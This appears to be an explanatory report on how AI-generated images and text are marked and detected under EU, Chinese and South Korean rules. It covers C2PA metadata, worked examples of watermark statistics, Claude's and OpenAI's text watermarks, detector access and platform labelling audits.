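### What C2PA adds, and what the EU Code leaves optional

The EU Code does not name a technology for signed metadata. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA meets the Code's criteria.

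A C2PA record can describe a file's history as well as its origin. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of the dry station with a camera that supports C2PA, an AI tool adds the water, and an editor crops the result. Each program can add a signed record that refers to the previous one. Software that reads the file can then show that the station is real and the water is not. The Chinese entry has no field for this distinction. C2PA marks AI output with a vocabulary from IPTC, in which "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means that a trained model created the content. On 30 July 2026, three days before Article 50 began to apply, C2PA published a guide to such statements, *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026).

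The Code itself asks for less. The table compares its metadata rules for signatories with the Chinese entry.

| Information | China | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| AI made or altered the content | Required | Required |
| Company that runs the AI system | Required, as a name or code | Encouraged |
| Unique content number | Required | No rule |
| Time | No field | Time stamp required where available; time of generation encouraged |
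| Name of the AI system | No separate field | Encouraged |
| Model and version | No separate field | Optional |
| Type of edit, such as removing an object | No field | Encouraged |
| Digital signature | Optional | Required |

China requires a record that can be traced to a company, but the record need not be secure. The EU Code requires a secure record and does not require it to name the company, although the certificate behind a signature normally identifies the signer. The difference in content numbers matters more for privacy. The Code asks signatories to keep privacy-sensitive details out of the additional information they record. If such details are strictly necessary or a user asks for them, recording them must comply with data protection law, and they should go in a separate part of the metadata.

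Signatories also have duties concerning metadata that others have written. If a user uploads a picture with a C2PA record and asks an AI system to edit it, the provider must preserve the record as far as technically feasible, unless a legitimate operation requires changing the record. The provider's terms of use or documentation must prohibit people from intentionally removing the metadata. For open-source systems, the documentation need only recommend keeping it.

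### Text without a file

Plain text has no separate place to store a company code or a signature, and anything added to the characters would become part of the text. Copying a chatbot's answer into an email, for example, transfers only the characters. The EU Code therefore does not require metadata for what it calls free-form text and relies on a watermark instead.

A PDF or word-processor document can hold metadata as well as text. The Code calls text in such files "containerised text" and requires signed metadata for it. A paragraph copied out of the document loses this metadata.

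China's metadata duty also applies to files. TC260 adopted a separate guide for text files, listed in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text Content*. Text that a user copies from a chat window has no file to hold the metadata entry, so in practice the visible label has to identify it as AI-generated.

### South Korea: metadata as one option

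In Korea, metadata and a notice at download are enough for an exported cartoon of a dragon, but not for the realistic picture of a station. A C2PA record written for the European market would presumably serve as the metadata for the dragon.

AI-generated files are harder to audit in South Korea because companies can choose between metadata and a visible label. A picture without metadata may come from a company that chose a visible logo. In China, if an AI-generated picture lacks the metadata entry, either the generator broke the rules or the entry was lost later.

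### One picture with both records

The station picture can carry both the Chinese entry and a C2PA record because they are stored in different parts of the file. In a JPEG, the Chinese entry is normally in the XMP data in segment APP1, while C2PA uses segment APP11. IPTC likewise treats XMP and the C2PA record as alternative places to store its own AI term.

A generator that adds both the Chinese entry and a C2PA record must write the Chinese entry first and sign afterwards, because the C2PA hash normally covers everything in the file except the C2PA record, including the Chinese entry.

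When someone uploads the file to a Chinese platform, Chinese law requires the platform to add its code and content number to the Chinese entry. This changes the file, so the old C2PA hash no longer matches, and C2PA software will report that someone altered the file after signing. The platform could avoid this by adding its own C2PA record of the change, but the Labelling Measures do not require one.

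It is also unclear whether the Standard lets a file carry both the Chinese label and a C2PA statement that AI made the picture. The Standard does not mention C2PA, but it allows only one implicit label in a file's metadata and defines such a label broadly enough to include the C2PA statement. Read literally, the rule would forbid having both. More plausibly, it only forbids two entries in the Chinese format, which could contradict each other.

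If both records survive, each side's software is likely to read only its own. Alibaba Cloud's *Image Moderation Enhanced Edition 2.0* describes a detection service that searches an image's metadata for the implicit label and returns the AIGC data. A C2PA reader would show who signed the file and how it was made, but would probably not interpret the Chinese codes. A Chinese platform could therefore find no label it recognises in a European picture that carries only a C2PA record. Unless the platform also reads C2PA, any label it applies would depend on what the user declares or what the platform detects.

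TikTok's owner already worked with two metadata systems before the Chinese rules applied. Feng reported in *TikTok automatically tags external AI-generated content* that TikTok had begun to label content from other services by reading its metadata. Its Chinese sister app, Douyin, had published its own metadata standard, which the Chinese industry had not yet widely adopted.

### How many generators mark their output

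*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 of the most widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. The study covered marking in general, not only metadata. It describes the market before the Chinese and European duties took effect, so it is weak evidence of current compliance.

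Newer evidence suggests more marking but is less systematic. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a senior official of China's internet regulator says that the major platforms moved quickly to comply and that labelling expanded rapidly. The official's agency is responsible for the rules, so this is weaker evidence than an independent audit. In Europe, signatories to the provider section of the EU Code have committed to signed metadata, but signing the Code does not show that every product complies, and the deadline for older systems has only just passed.

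According to Adobe's *C2PA metadata in Creative Studio*, the tool's AI assistant always attaches a C2PA record to the images it generates and keeps the record when it crops or resizes an image.

### How metadata gets lost

Cropping a picture in another program may remove the record from the file's metadata. Editing software usually writes a new file when it saves a picture, and it copies only the metadata its developers programmed it to copy. Converting a file to another format can also remove the record.

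Platforms often shrink uploaded pictures and save them in a format that loads faster, which can delete the metadata. Some services also delete metadata on purpose because it can include the location where a photograph was taken. A platform could remove the location and keep the AI record, but this requires software that distinguishes between the two.

A Chinese platform that identifies a picture as AI-generated must write its details into the metadata, so the copy it distributes should contain an entry even if the original entry was lost. In the EU, the Code only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata.

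It is harder to measure how often metadata survives an upload than to show that it can be lost. The low share of labelled deepfakes in the four-platform audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues does not measure this. A label can be missing because the generator never wrote a record, because the record was lost before or during the upload, or because the platform had the record and did not act on it. A researcher could separate these causes only by uploading files with known records, downloading them and comparing the metadata. The result would hold only for the tested platforms and file formats, and only until a platform changed its software.

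## Watermarks inside the content

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a platform shrinks the picture of the flooded station and deletes its metadata. It carries much less information than a metadata record, and a detector can only estimate the probability that it is present.

### Required, encouraged or optional

The European Commission's Code mentions watermarks, although Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act does not. Signatories add both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to images, sound, video, and text in files such as PDFs. They add only a watermark to plain text.

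The drafters chose two layers because they found that in most cases no single technique meets all the requirements of Article 50(2). Puccetti (2026) came to the same conclusion about text in a study for the Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*. Signed metadata is very hard to forge but easy to remove. A robust watermark is harder to remove, but someone can change what a text says while leaving the watermark in place, so that the new content is attributed to the AI provider. Combining the two layers does not fully solve this, because a forger can delete the metadata first.

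| Content | EU Code | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, sound and video | Signed metadata and a watermark | Metadata required; watermark encouraged | For exported files, a watermark, metadata or a visible label; always a visible label if realistic |
| Text in a file | Signed metadata and, unless the text is very short, a watermark | Metadata required; watermark encouraged | For exported files, a watermark, metadata or a visible label |
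| Plain text longer than 200 tokens | Watermark | Watermark encouraged | Notice in the service |
| Plain text shorter than 200 tokens | No mark | Watermark encouraged | Notice in the service |

The Code treats text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, as "very short text", which current techniques often cannot mark with even basic reliability. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, and averages about three-quarters of an English word. A signatory can leave a chatbot's 100-word answer unmarked, even though it may fall under Article 50(2). The drafters expect the threshold to drop as techniques improve.

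The Code accepts one layer instead of two for a physical product that generates mainly instructions, as long as technical measures keep the output from leaving the product. A signatory may also use a single technique for other content if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well as two layers. Providers may keep a log or a fingerprint of their output (a compact description that software can look up later), but neither is sufficient alone.

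A provider can comply with the Chinese or Korean rules without using a watermark. Text copied from a Chinese chatbot may therefore carry no machine-readable mark.

### How an image watermark works

The simplest image watermark adds a faint pattern to the picture. Suppose the station picture measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255. A secret key generates a pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, seemingly at random. The generator adds this pattern to the picture, which changes each pixel by a single brightness level, too little for anyone to see.

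The detector has the same key, so it can recreate the pattern. It subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the result by the pattern's value at that point, and averages the million products. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products nearly cancel out. If brightness typically varies by about 50 levels, chance moves the average by only about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05. In the marked picture, the pattern multiplied by itself adds 1 at every pixel, so the average is about 1, or twenty times the typical chance deviation.

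This textbook scheme tolerates a little noise or a change of contrast but fails if someone crops the picture, because the detector then compares each pixel with the wrong part of the pattern. The EU Code calls the first kind of change "in-place modification" and the second "desynchronisation", which also includes rotating, mirroring and resizing. Strong compression is also a problem because it discards the kind of fine detail that makes up the pattern. Practical systems often train two neural networks together, one to embed the mark and the other to find it after cropping, compression and similar edits.

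Many watermarks carry a short message, and a detector can test for the mark by counting how many bits match that message. Suppose the message is 48 bits long. In an unmarked picture, the detector would read 48 essentially random bits, and about half would match by chance. The probability that at least 41 match is about 1 in 3.2 million. A provider could therefore accept 41 matches as proof of a watermark and still detect the mark after editing has corrupted seven bits.

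A company can add the watermark to a finished picture or build it into the generation process. Under the Code, an app company may use a third party's watermark, such as one built into the model, but the company remains responsible for the result. OpenAI uses both layers, adding C2PA metadata and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to images from ChatGPT and its API.

### A text watermark, step by step

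A watermark in text can use the many points where several words would serve equally well, since text has no brightness that software could shift unnoticed. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) distinguishes between techniques that stamp tokens or texts from outside the language model and techniques that work inside the model or its generation process. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen to mark text while the model generates it.

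In the textbook version, the software repeats four steps for every token:

1. It combines a secret key with the last few tokens and computes a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. It uses this number to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest.
3. It slightly raises the probability of every favoured token.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities and starts again with a new division.

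Because the division changes at each step, a word favoured in one sentence may not be favoured in the next, so a reader cannot find the watermark by looking for suspicious words. The detector uses the key to recreate each division and counts how many tokens in the text were favoured. It does not need the language model for this.

The count then has to be compared with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

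Here T is the number of tokens the detector checks, g is the number of favoured tokens among them, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that the key favours at each step. An unmarked text should contain about γT favoured tokens. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that number. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT.

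Suppose the key favours half the vocabulary, so γ = 0.5, and the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens to 65%. A text of 200 tokens then has 130 favoured ones, compared with the 100 expected without a watermark. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z = 30/7.1 ≈ 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

A 60-token text with the same 65% has 39 favoured tokens, compared with an expected 30. The standard deviation is about 3.9, so z ≈ 2.3, a score that about 1 in 100 unmarked texts would reach. The watermark is equally strong in both texts, but the shorter one provides much weaker evidence of it. With these values, z equals 0.3√T, so doubling the score requires four times as much text.

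Detectors also miss more marks in short texts. Suppose a provider accepts one false alarm in 100 and sets its threshold at z = 2.3. Marked texts of 60 tokens average 39 favoured tokens, which is roughly the threshold, so only about half would reach it. At 200 tokens, about 98% would. A provider could make short texts easier to detect by favouring its chosen words more strongly, but the model would then more often pick a word that fits less well.

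### Watermarks that leave the odds unchanged

Large AI companies have deployed schemes that differ from the textbook one, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. The textbook scheme makes favoured words more likely than the model itself would. In *TextSeal*, a Meta paper, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) call such schemes "distortionary" and build on an alternative that goes back to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI.

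Language models choose words partly at random. The model gives each candidate word a probability, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Aaronson's method keeps the probabilities the same but replaces the random numbers used in the draw with numbers computed from the key.

Suppose a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. The software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate, for example 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey". It then raises each R to the power of 1/p, where p is the word's probability, and picks the word with the larger result. "Overcast" gets 0.32 and "grey" gets 0.41, so the software picks "grey". Different preceding words would produce different values of R, and over many cases with these same probabilities the software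 would still pick "overcast" 60% of the time.

The winning tokens tend to have high values of R, so the detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). The average is 1 per token in unmarked text and higher in marked text. For a marked text of T tokens, the expected total is at least T + 0.645H, where H is the text's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices were. If the model was almost certain of every token, H is close to zero and the watermark is barely detectable, however long the text is.

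A watermark that leaves the odds of each word unchanged can still change the odds of a whole text. If the same few words recur, the key produces the same numbers again, and the model can get stuck in a loop. The basic method also gives the same answer every time a user repeats a prompt. Sander and colleagues reduce both problems by switching at random between two keys. SynthID-Text, which Google developed and uses in its Gemini models, instead draws several candidate words and uses keyed numbers to pick one through a knockout tournament.

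### Claude's watermark

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would watermark the text its Claude models generate to comply with the EU AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content*, the watermark applies to all models launched on or after 2 August, in every Claude product, and older models will follow. The page described the mark as imperceptible but did not explain how it worked. On 14 August, the company published *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which identifies the method as a version of SynthID-Text.

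The watermark carries no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation, whereas the Chinese metadata entry has a content number that a company can link to an account. A positive result means only that Claude probably helped to produce the text. If the result is negative, the text could still be AI-generated, since another company's model would use a different key.

Claude's watermark covers some text that EU law does not require anyone to mark. The EU Guidelines exclude translations and source code from the marking duty, but Claude's translations carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word. In code, the mark can appear where the wording is arbitrary, such as comments. Proofreading is less clear. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that text may test positive even if Claude only proofread it, but Anthropic later explained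 that a few corrections are often too little to detect.

This could cause trouble for people who write in a second language. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, points out that the watermark cannot show whether AI wrote a text, edited it or only checked its grammar. It cites a British Council estimate that about four people use English as an additional language for every native speaker. An employee who drafts a report and has Claude rework the English could get the same positive result as one who has Claude write all of it.

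Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. OpenAI decided in October to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the EU, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can turn on the watermark for some of those models, but it is off by default. Article 50 places the marking duty on the company that runs the app, so a European app built on one of these models may produce unmarked text until its maker changes the setting or adds another mark.

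### Does a watermark make writing worse?

Anthropic's announcement started a dispute about the quality of AI writing. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology writer Gruber (2026) argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are similar, but a careful writer would have a reason to prefer one. Gruber accepts that speed and cost limit the quality of AI text, because users benefit from faster and cheaper output. A watermark does nothing for the user, so he thinks it should not influence a single word.

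Gruber described a scheme with lists of favoured and disfavoured words. The objection is strong against that design, which pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have chosen less often, but weaker against Claude's watermark, which by Anthropic's account changes only the source of the randomness. Without the watermark, Claude would still draw from the candidate words at random, so it would not reliably pick the best one either. Anthropic compares the watermark to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as random, but someone who knows pi can later recognise the game.

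The replies to Gruber also raised a problem of measurement. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, notes that many people asked how anyone would define or measure the quality of a text in the first place. The available tests use readers' preferences and scores on standard tasks:

- Google compared users' ratings of almost 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without, and found no statistically significant difference.
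- Sander and colleagues had people compare pairs of texts 6,000 times in five languages, and found no perceptible difference in quality. Accuracy on 12 standard tests also held up.
- Anthropic found no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests.

All three companies have an interest in this result, but Puccetti, an independent expert, also concluded that marking techniques do not significantly lower text quality. The tests are good evidence that ordinary users will not notice the watermark. They cannot rule out an occasional worse word, which is Gruber's objection, but such words also occur by chance in text without a watermark.

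The leaders of the group that drafted the EU Code's section for providers also rejected the criticism in replies to the news outlet Euractiv, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* summarises (Uuk, 2026). Kalina Bontcheva, the group's chair, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. Dino Pedreschi, a vice-chair, agreed, and a Commission spokesperson denied that the rules make AI output worse.

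Bontcheva's reason for the threshold differs from the Code's, which concerns only the reliability of detection. The two reasons are compatible, because a provider would have to interfere more with the wording of a short text to make it detectable. Bontcheva and Pedreschi co-wrote the rule, so they are not neutral, but the published tests support them on this point.

Watermarking can also change how a model responds and make it less secure, according to research reported in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026). Comparing the style of two harmless answers would not reveal this, so providers would have to repeat their safety tests with the watermark switched on.

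### Four requirements and no pass mark

The EU Code explains what signatories have to show for each of the four qualities that Article 50(2) requires as far as is technically feasible:

| Requirement | Meaning in the Code | How signatories assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can access the detection result and understand it | By assessing the detection function with users in mind; panel studies are optional |
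| Reliable | The detector distinguishes the provider's marked output from other content | Error rates on unaltered content of different lengths, sizes and subjects |
| Robust | Detection still works after ordinary editing and deliberate attacks | The same error rates after such changes |
| Interoperable | Detection works across different companies' systems | In stages, with a first shared solution for watermarks due by 2 February 2027 |

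Puccetti uses "effective" to describe a technique's ability to tell AI text from human text, which the Code calls reliability. The Code gives "effective" an unusual meaning, under which a technically excellent detector would be ineffective if users misunderstood its result.

The Code requires signatories to achieve "a high level of reliability" and low error rates, but it sets no numerical threshold for any of the four. All the layers are assessed together, so strong metadata can partly make up for a weak watermark in an image file, while plain text has no second layer to compensate.

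Until the AI Office or others recognise common benchmarks, each company tests its system using internal benchmarks and industry practice. One company might report its detection rate at one false alarm in 100 and another at one in 10,000, so their figures would not be comparable. This flexibility makes sense while the techniques are changing quickly, but the authorities must decide case by case whether a weak result reflects the limits of the technology or a lack of effort.

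### How much editing a watermark survives

Rijo reports test results that OpenAI published for its text watermark, textGrain. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of unedited psychology passages of 200 tokens and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less freedom to choose its words.

Changing 25% of the words reduced detection to 17%. The textbook scheme suggests why. If the key works with the four preceding tokens, the detector can score a token correctly only if that token and the four before it are intact. With a quarter of the tokens changed at random, the chance of this is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The score of 4.2 for the 200-token example would then drop to about 1.0, which many unmarked texts reach. OpenAI's method may use a different number of tokens, but any watermark that depends on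 the preceding words has this weakness.

Mixing AI text with human writing also hides the mark. If someone pastes the 200-token example into a document with 1,800 tokens of human text, the detector would find about 1,030 favoured tokens, compared with the 1,000 expected by chance. The score falls to 1.3, even though the AI passage is unchanged. Sander and colleagues address this by searching a document for marked sections instead of scoring it as a whole. Their method still detected the mark with high confidence when marked text made up only a tenth of the document, while detectors that scored the whole document failed.

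These results fall well short of what the EU Code describes. Its list of "typical processing operations" that a marking solution should withstand includes replacing words, paraphrasing, and translating a text into another language and back. According to Rijo, OpenAI's mark mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text. OpenAI could argue that nothing better is technically feasible yet. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

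False alarms matter as much as missed marks. If a detector had a false-alarm rate of one in 100, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer essays but miss more AI text. The Code therefore lets signatories restrict their detectors for plain text to verified experts. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quotes Aaronson as "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public still lacks effective detectors.

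Image watermarks can be much more robust than text watermarks, because a picture has far more places to hide a signal. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez and colleagues cropped AI-generated images to a tenth of their content and still identified the source of more than 90% of them, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. This was a research system, so the figure doesn't show how well current products perform. Under the Code, image marks should survive compression, screenshots, cropping, resizing, printing and scanning, and being filmed on a screen. According to a study on visual content for the European Commission (2026), providers also have to balance effectiveness against privacy, accessibility, interoperability and cost.

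Someone who tries to remove a watermark from an image or text can still succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes Claude's mark, though it questions whether the result still counts as AI-generated. The Code requires signatories to test their marks against deliberate attacks and forbids them to offer or promote tools for circumventing the marks. Models that anyone can download pose a further problem because, as Puccetti notes, individuals can retrain them to behave differently. Watermarks are therefore most useful for identifying AI content that people pass on without trying to hide its origin.

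## Detection by platforms and the public

A machine-readable mark informs viewers only if someone checks for it after publication. China requires platforms to check. In the EU, the provider of the AI system must supply a detector, but the AI Act does not require platforms or viewers to use it. South Korea's AI Basic Act does not require anyone to check.

### China: confirmed, possible or suspected

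Article 6 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's Labelling Measures divides AI content on platforms into three classes.

| What the platform finds | Class | What the notice tells viewers |
|---|---|---|
| A mark in the file's metadata | Confirmed | The content is AI-generated |
| No mark, but the user declares the content | Possible | The content may be AI-generated |
| No mark or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected | Someone suspects that the content is AI-generated |

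In each case, the platform places a prominent notice around the content and records the content's class and the platform's details in the metadata. If the platform finds no mark, declaration or trace, it adds no notice or metadata.

The classes in Article 6 depend more on the type of evidence than on its strength. A user who declares a clip as AI-generated normally knows that it is, but viewers are told only that it may be. A watermark isn't part of the metadata, so Article 6, read literally, puts a picture with only a watermark in the "suspected" class.

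Platforms must check the metadata, but Article 6 does not expressly require them to search for other traces. It only prescribes what they must do after detecting some, and it sets no minimum detection rate. A platform with a weak detector could miss most unmarked content and still argue that it complied.

### Human-made work with an AI notice

If a photographer posts a genuine picture of a flood and the platform's software mistakes compression errors for traces of AI, viewers will see a notice that casts doubt on the picture. The Labelling Measures do not define "traces", limit the error rate, provide an appeal procedure or require the platform to inform the photographer. Article 10 forbids harming other people's rights through improper labelling, which might support a complaint, but the photographer would have to pursue it through other laws or the platform's own procedures.

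A mistaken suspicion can also spread, because the platform records it in the file. If someone downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere, the next platform will find the record. That platform should not treat a suspicion as confirmation, but the Measures contain no procedure for clearing the record.

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many wrong notices. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 human-made pictures and 10,000 AI pictures that have no mark or declaration. Its detector finds 80% of the AI pictures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the human-made ones. It labels 8,000 AI pictures and 5,000 human-made pictures as suspected AI content, so 38% of these notices are wrong. If better marking reduces the number of unmarked AI pictures to 2,000, the same detector finds 1,600 of them but still flags 5,000 human-made pictures, and the share of wrong notices rises to 76%.

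### The EU: a detector for anyone who wants to check

The European Commission treats marking and detection as two parts of the same duty under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. A company that runs an AI video app, for example, must mark its clips and also give people exposed to them a way to check whether they are AI-generated. People as well as software must be able to read the result.

Article 50(5) requires this information no later than a person's first exposure to the content. For detection results, the Commission takes this to mean the moment when someone opens the detector to verify the content. The duty therefore helps viewers who already have doubts, since someone who believes the flood clip has no reason to look for a detector.

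Signatories to the European Commission's Code can offer their detector as software, an online service or a public specification that others can build on. They need a detection method for each type of mark they use, and each result should indicate whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. The detector is free, except that providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if it is expensive to run. They may never charge authorities, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools or civil society organisations.

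If the general public may see the content, the public must have access to the detector. The exception is the detector for watermarks in plain text. Because an unreliable result could mislead people, signatories may limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as fact-checkers, researchers and the police. Under the Code, this restriction is temporary, but its end date depends on technical progress. Until then, the public may have no official way to check whether a chatbot wrote an anonymous post.

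The Code is even more cautious about forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI without relying on a mark. It is optional, and signatories may restrict the results to experts because the drafters did not consider the technique mature enough. Chinese platforms can use the same kind of evidence to classify content as "suspected", and they must show the result to everyone.

Online detectors create a privacy risk because a journalist who checks a leaked recording may have to send a copy to an AI company. Under the Code, the company must delete the file immediately after the check and may keep only minimal records, such as traffic logs, for security. It may not use the file for other purposes, apart from narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse and improving the service with the user's consent. The Code encourages detectors that need only a derivative of the file that does not reveal its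 meaning. A detector that runs on the journalist's own computer does not require sending the file to the company at all.

Users can also request a digitally signed copy of the result, with a time stamp and a hash of the file. A newspaper could keep this as proof of what the detector reported on a given day. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still detect old marks. A provider that closes down without a replacement gives its detector to the authorities, so the public may lose access.

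In an early test of these tools in August 2026, the online publication Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six and fooled five. It published the result during the transition period for older systems, so a missing detector was not necessarily a violation.

### Four ways to connect the detectors

The Code also requires signatories to make their detectors work together. A viewer usually doesn't know which company's system made a picture, and so might otherwise have to try one detector after another. Metadata already has a common standard, which signatories have had to use from the start. For watermarks, they have until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of four solutions:

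- a common access method, through which one tool can send queries to the relevant detectors and interpret their answers;
- a signpost, which is an openly readable mark in the content that identifies the right detector;
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories, which others can join;
- another solution that connects detectors about as well.

Signposts also reduce false alarms. A tool that sends a human-written text to 30 detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of getting at least one false alarm if the detectors' errors are independent. A tool that follows a signpost needs to use only one detector. But anyone can read a signpost, which probably makes it easier to find and remove. The hidden watermark might survive its removal, but the viewer would then have to try every detector.

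Each signatory can choose its own route, so the deadline will not necessarily produce a single tool for checking all AI content. The Code requires shared detectors to work with other detectors, and describes the arrangement as a first step towards common standards.

### Very large platforms and the Digital Services Act

The AI Act does not require platforms to label content merely because they host it. However, the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. One measure listed in its Article 35(1)(k) is to mark deepfakes prominently and give users an easy-to-use tool for reporting that content is artificial.

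*The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) describes this as a separate obligation for very large platforms. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to reduce the risks but does not prescribe labels. Their reading fits the text better, since Article 35 lists possible measures. However, the Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend labels and ask platforms to keep them when users reshare content. Under a 2025 code of conduct on disinformation, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also committed to policies against manipulative uses of generative AI.

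Article 35(1)(k) covers some content that the AI Act does not. According to the European Commission, it applies regardless of the technology used, so a platform might label realistic video game footage as well as AI output. It also applies whether a business or a private person posted the clip. On the largest platforms, it can therefore partly close the gap left by the AI Act's exemption for private use. It does not cover text or apply to smaller platforms.

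The two laws also overlap when users upload content. A business that posts a deepfake can use the platform's labelling tool to comply with Article 50(4), as long as the tool produces a clear label. If the tool doesn't, the business remains responsible. A label does not affect whether content is lawful, so the platform must still deal with a report that a labelled picture infringes copyright or shows child abuse.

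The public cannot easily check what platforms do. Platforms must submit their moderation decisions to an EU database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter the database for labelling decisions on Instagram, TikTok, X or YouTube. Only Instagram's entries allowed a meaningful breakdown for synthetic media. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% of its entries concerned such content, and in almost all of these cases Instagram had removed the content or shown it to fewer people.

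### One unlabelled picture in three jurisdictions

Suppose a private person makes a realistic picture of the flooded station with an app that follows local law and, in the EU, the Code. The person takes a screenshot, crops off any visible label and posts the result without declaring that it is AI-generated.

In China, the screenshot has no metadata entry, so the platform's first check finds nothing. The platform may still notice traces of AI and label the picture as suspected AI-generated content. If the app added an optional watermark, its provider might recognise the picture. However, the Labelling Measures do not require the provider to offer a detector to the platform or the public, so ordinary viewers depend almost entirely on the platform. Under Article 12, providers must share labelling information more widely to help fight crime, which could give the authorities another way to trace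 the picture.

In the EU, the picture should still contain a watermark, because under the Code, image marks should survive screenshots and cropping. Any viewer, fact-checker or platform that finds the right detector can learn that the provider's system made or altered the picture. They should not learn who asked for it, because the European Commission says that information about the creator should not be processed for marking and detection. If nobody checks, the picture stays unlabelled, and the private person who posted it has not breached Article 50.

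In South Korea, an app that generates a realistic picture must put a visible label on it but does not also have to add a watermark. If a user crops out the label, the picture may contain no sign of its origin. Platforms have no duty to look for one, and Article 31 does not require a public detector. A Korean viewer's best chance of identifying the picture as AI-generated is a mark that a global company adds to its images in every country. Rijsbosch and colleagues, for example, used free tools from OpenAI and Google to check images for those companies' marks.

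A detector that looks for marks cannot identify a picture as AI-generated if it was made with a downloaded model that adds none, and this is true in all three jurisdictions. Identifying such a picture requires forensic evidence, and only China clearly requires a platform that finds this evidence to add a notice.

### Who may remove a mark

China has the broadest ban on tampering. Article 10 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's Labelling Measures covers people who maliciously crop off a label, developers of apps that erase watermarks, and people who add a false AI mark to a rival's photograph.

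The ban covers only acts done "maliciously", a term the Measures do not define. A designer who crops a picture to fit a page probably isn't acting maliciously, and neither is a platform whose compression software deletes metadata. Software that removes all metadata can hide a picture's AI origin, but it can also keep a photographer's location private.

In the EU, Article 50 does not forbid ordinary users from removing a mark. The European Commission's Code relies on signatories to prohibit removal in their terms and avoid offering removal tools. It makes exceptions for legitimate processing, such as security audits and research.

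These commitments do not cover everyone who handles a file. A person who receives a picture from a friend may never have accepted the provider's terms, and an independent developer of a watermark remover can decline to sign the Code. The provider can close a user's account for breaking its terms, but the Code acknowledges that signatories cannot guarantee what happens to a file as it is passed on.

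The AI Basic Act offers even less protection, because it does not penalise users who remove a label. Other Korean laws may apply if someone uses the picture in a fraud or an election campaign, but the offence is then that use rather than the removal of the label.

### How often platforms label AI posts

Independent tests show that large platforms label much of the AI content they receive but miss a great deal of it, even when the file contains a standard mark.

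| Audit | Material | Posts with a platform label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 test posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, posted on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 (14%) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, test of September 2026 | 59 test uploads to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 36 (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 |
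| Rijsbosch and colleagues, posts collected in August 2026 | 43 deepfakes among 400 posts on risky topics | 14 (33%) |

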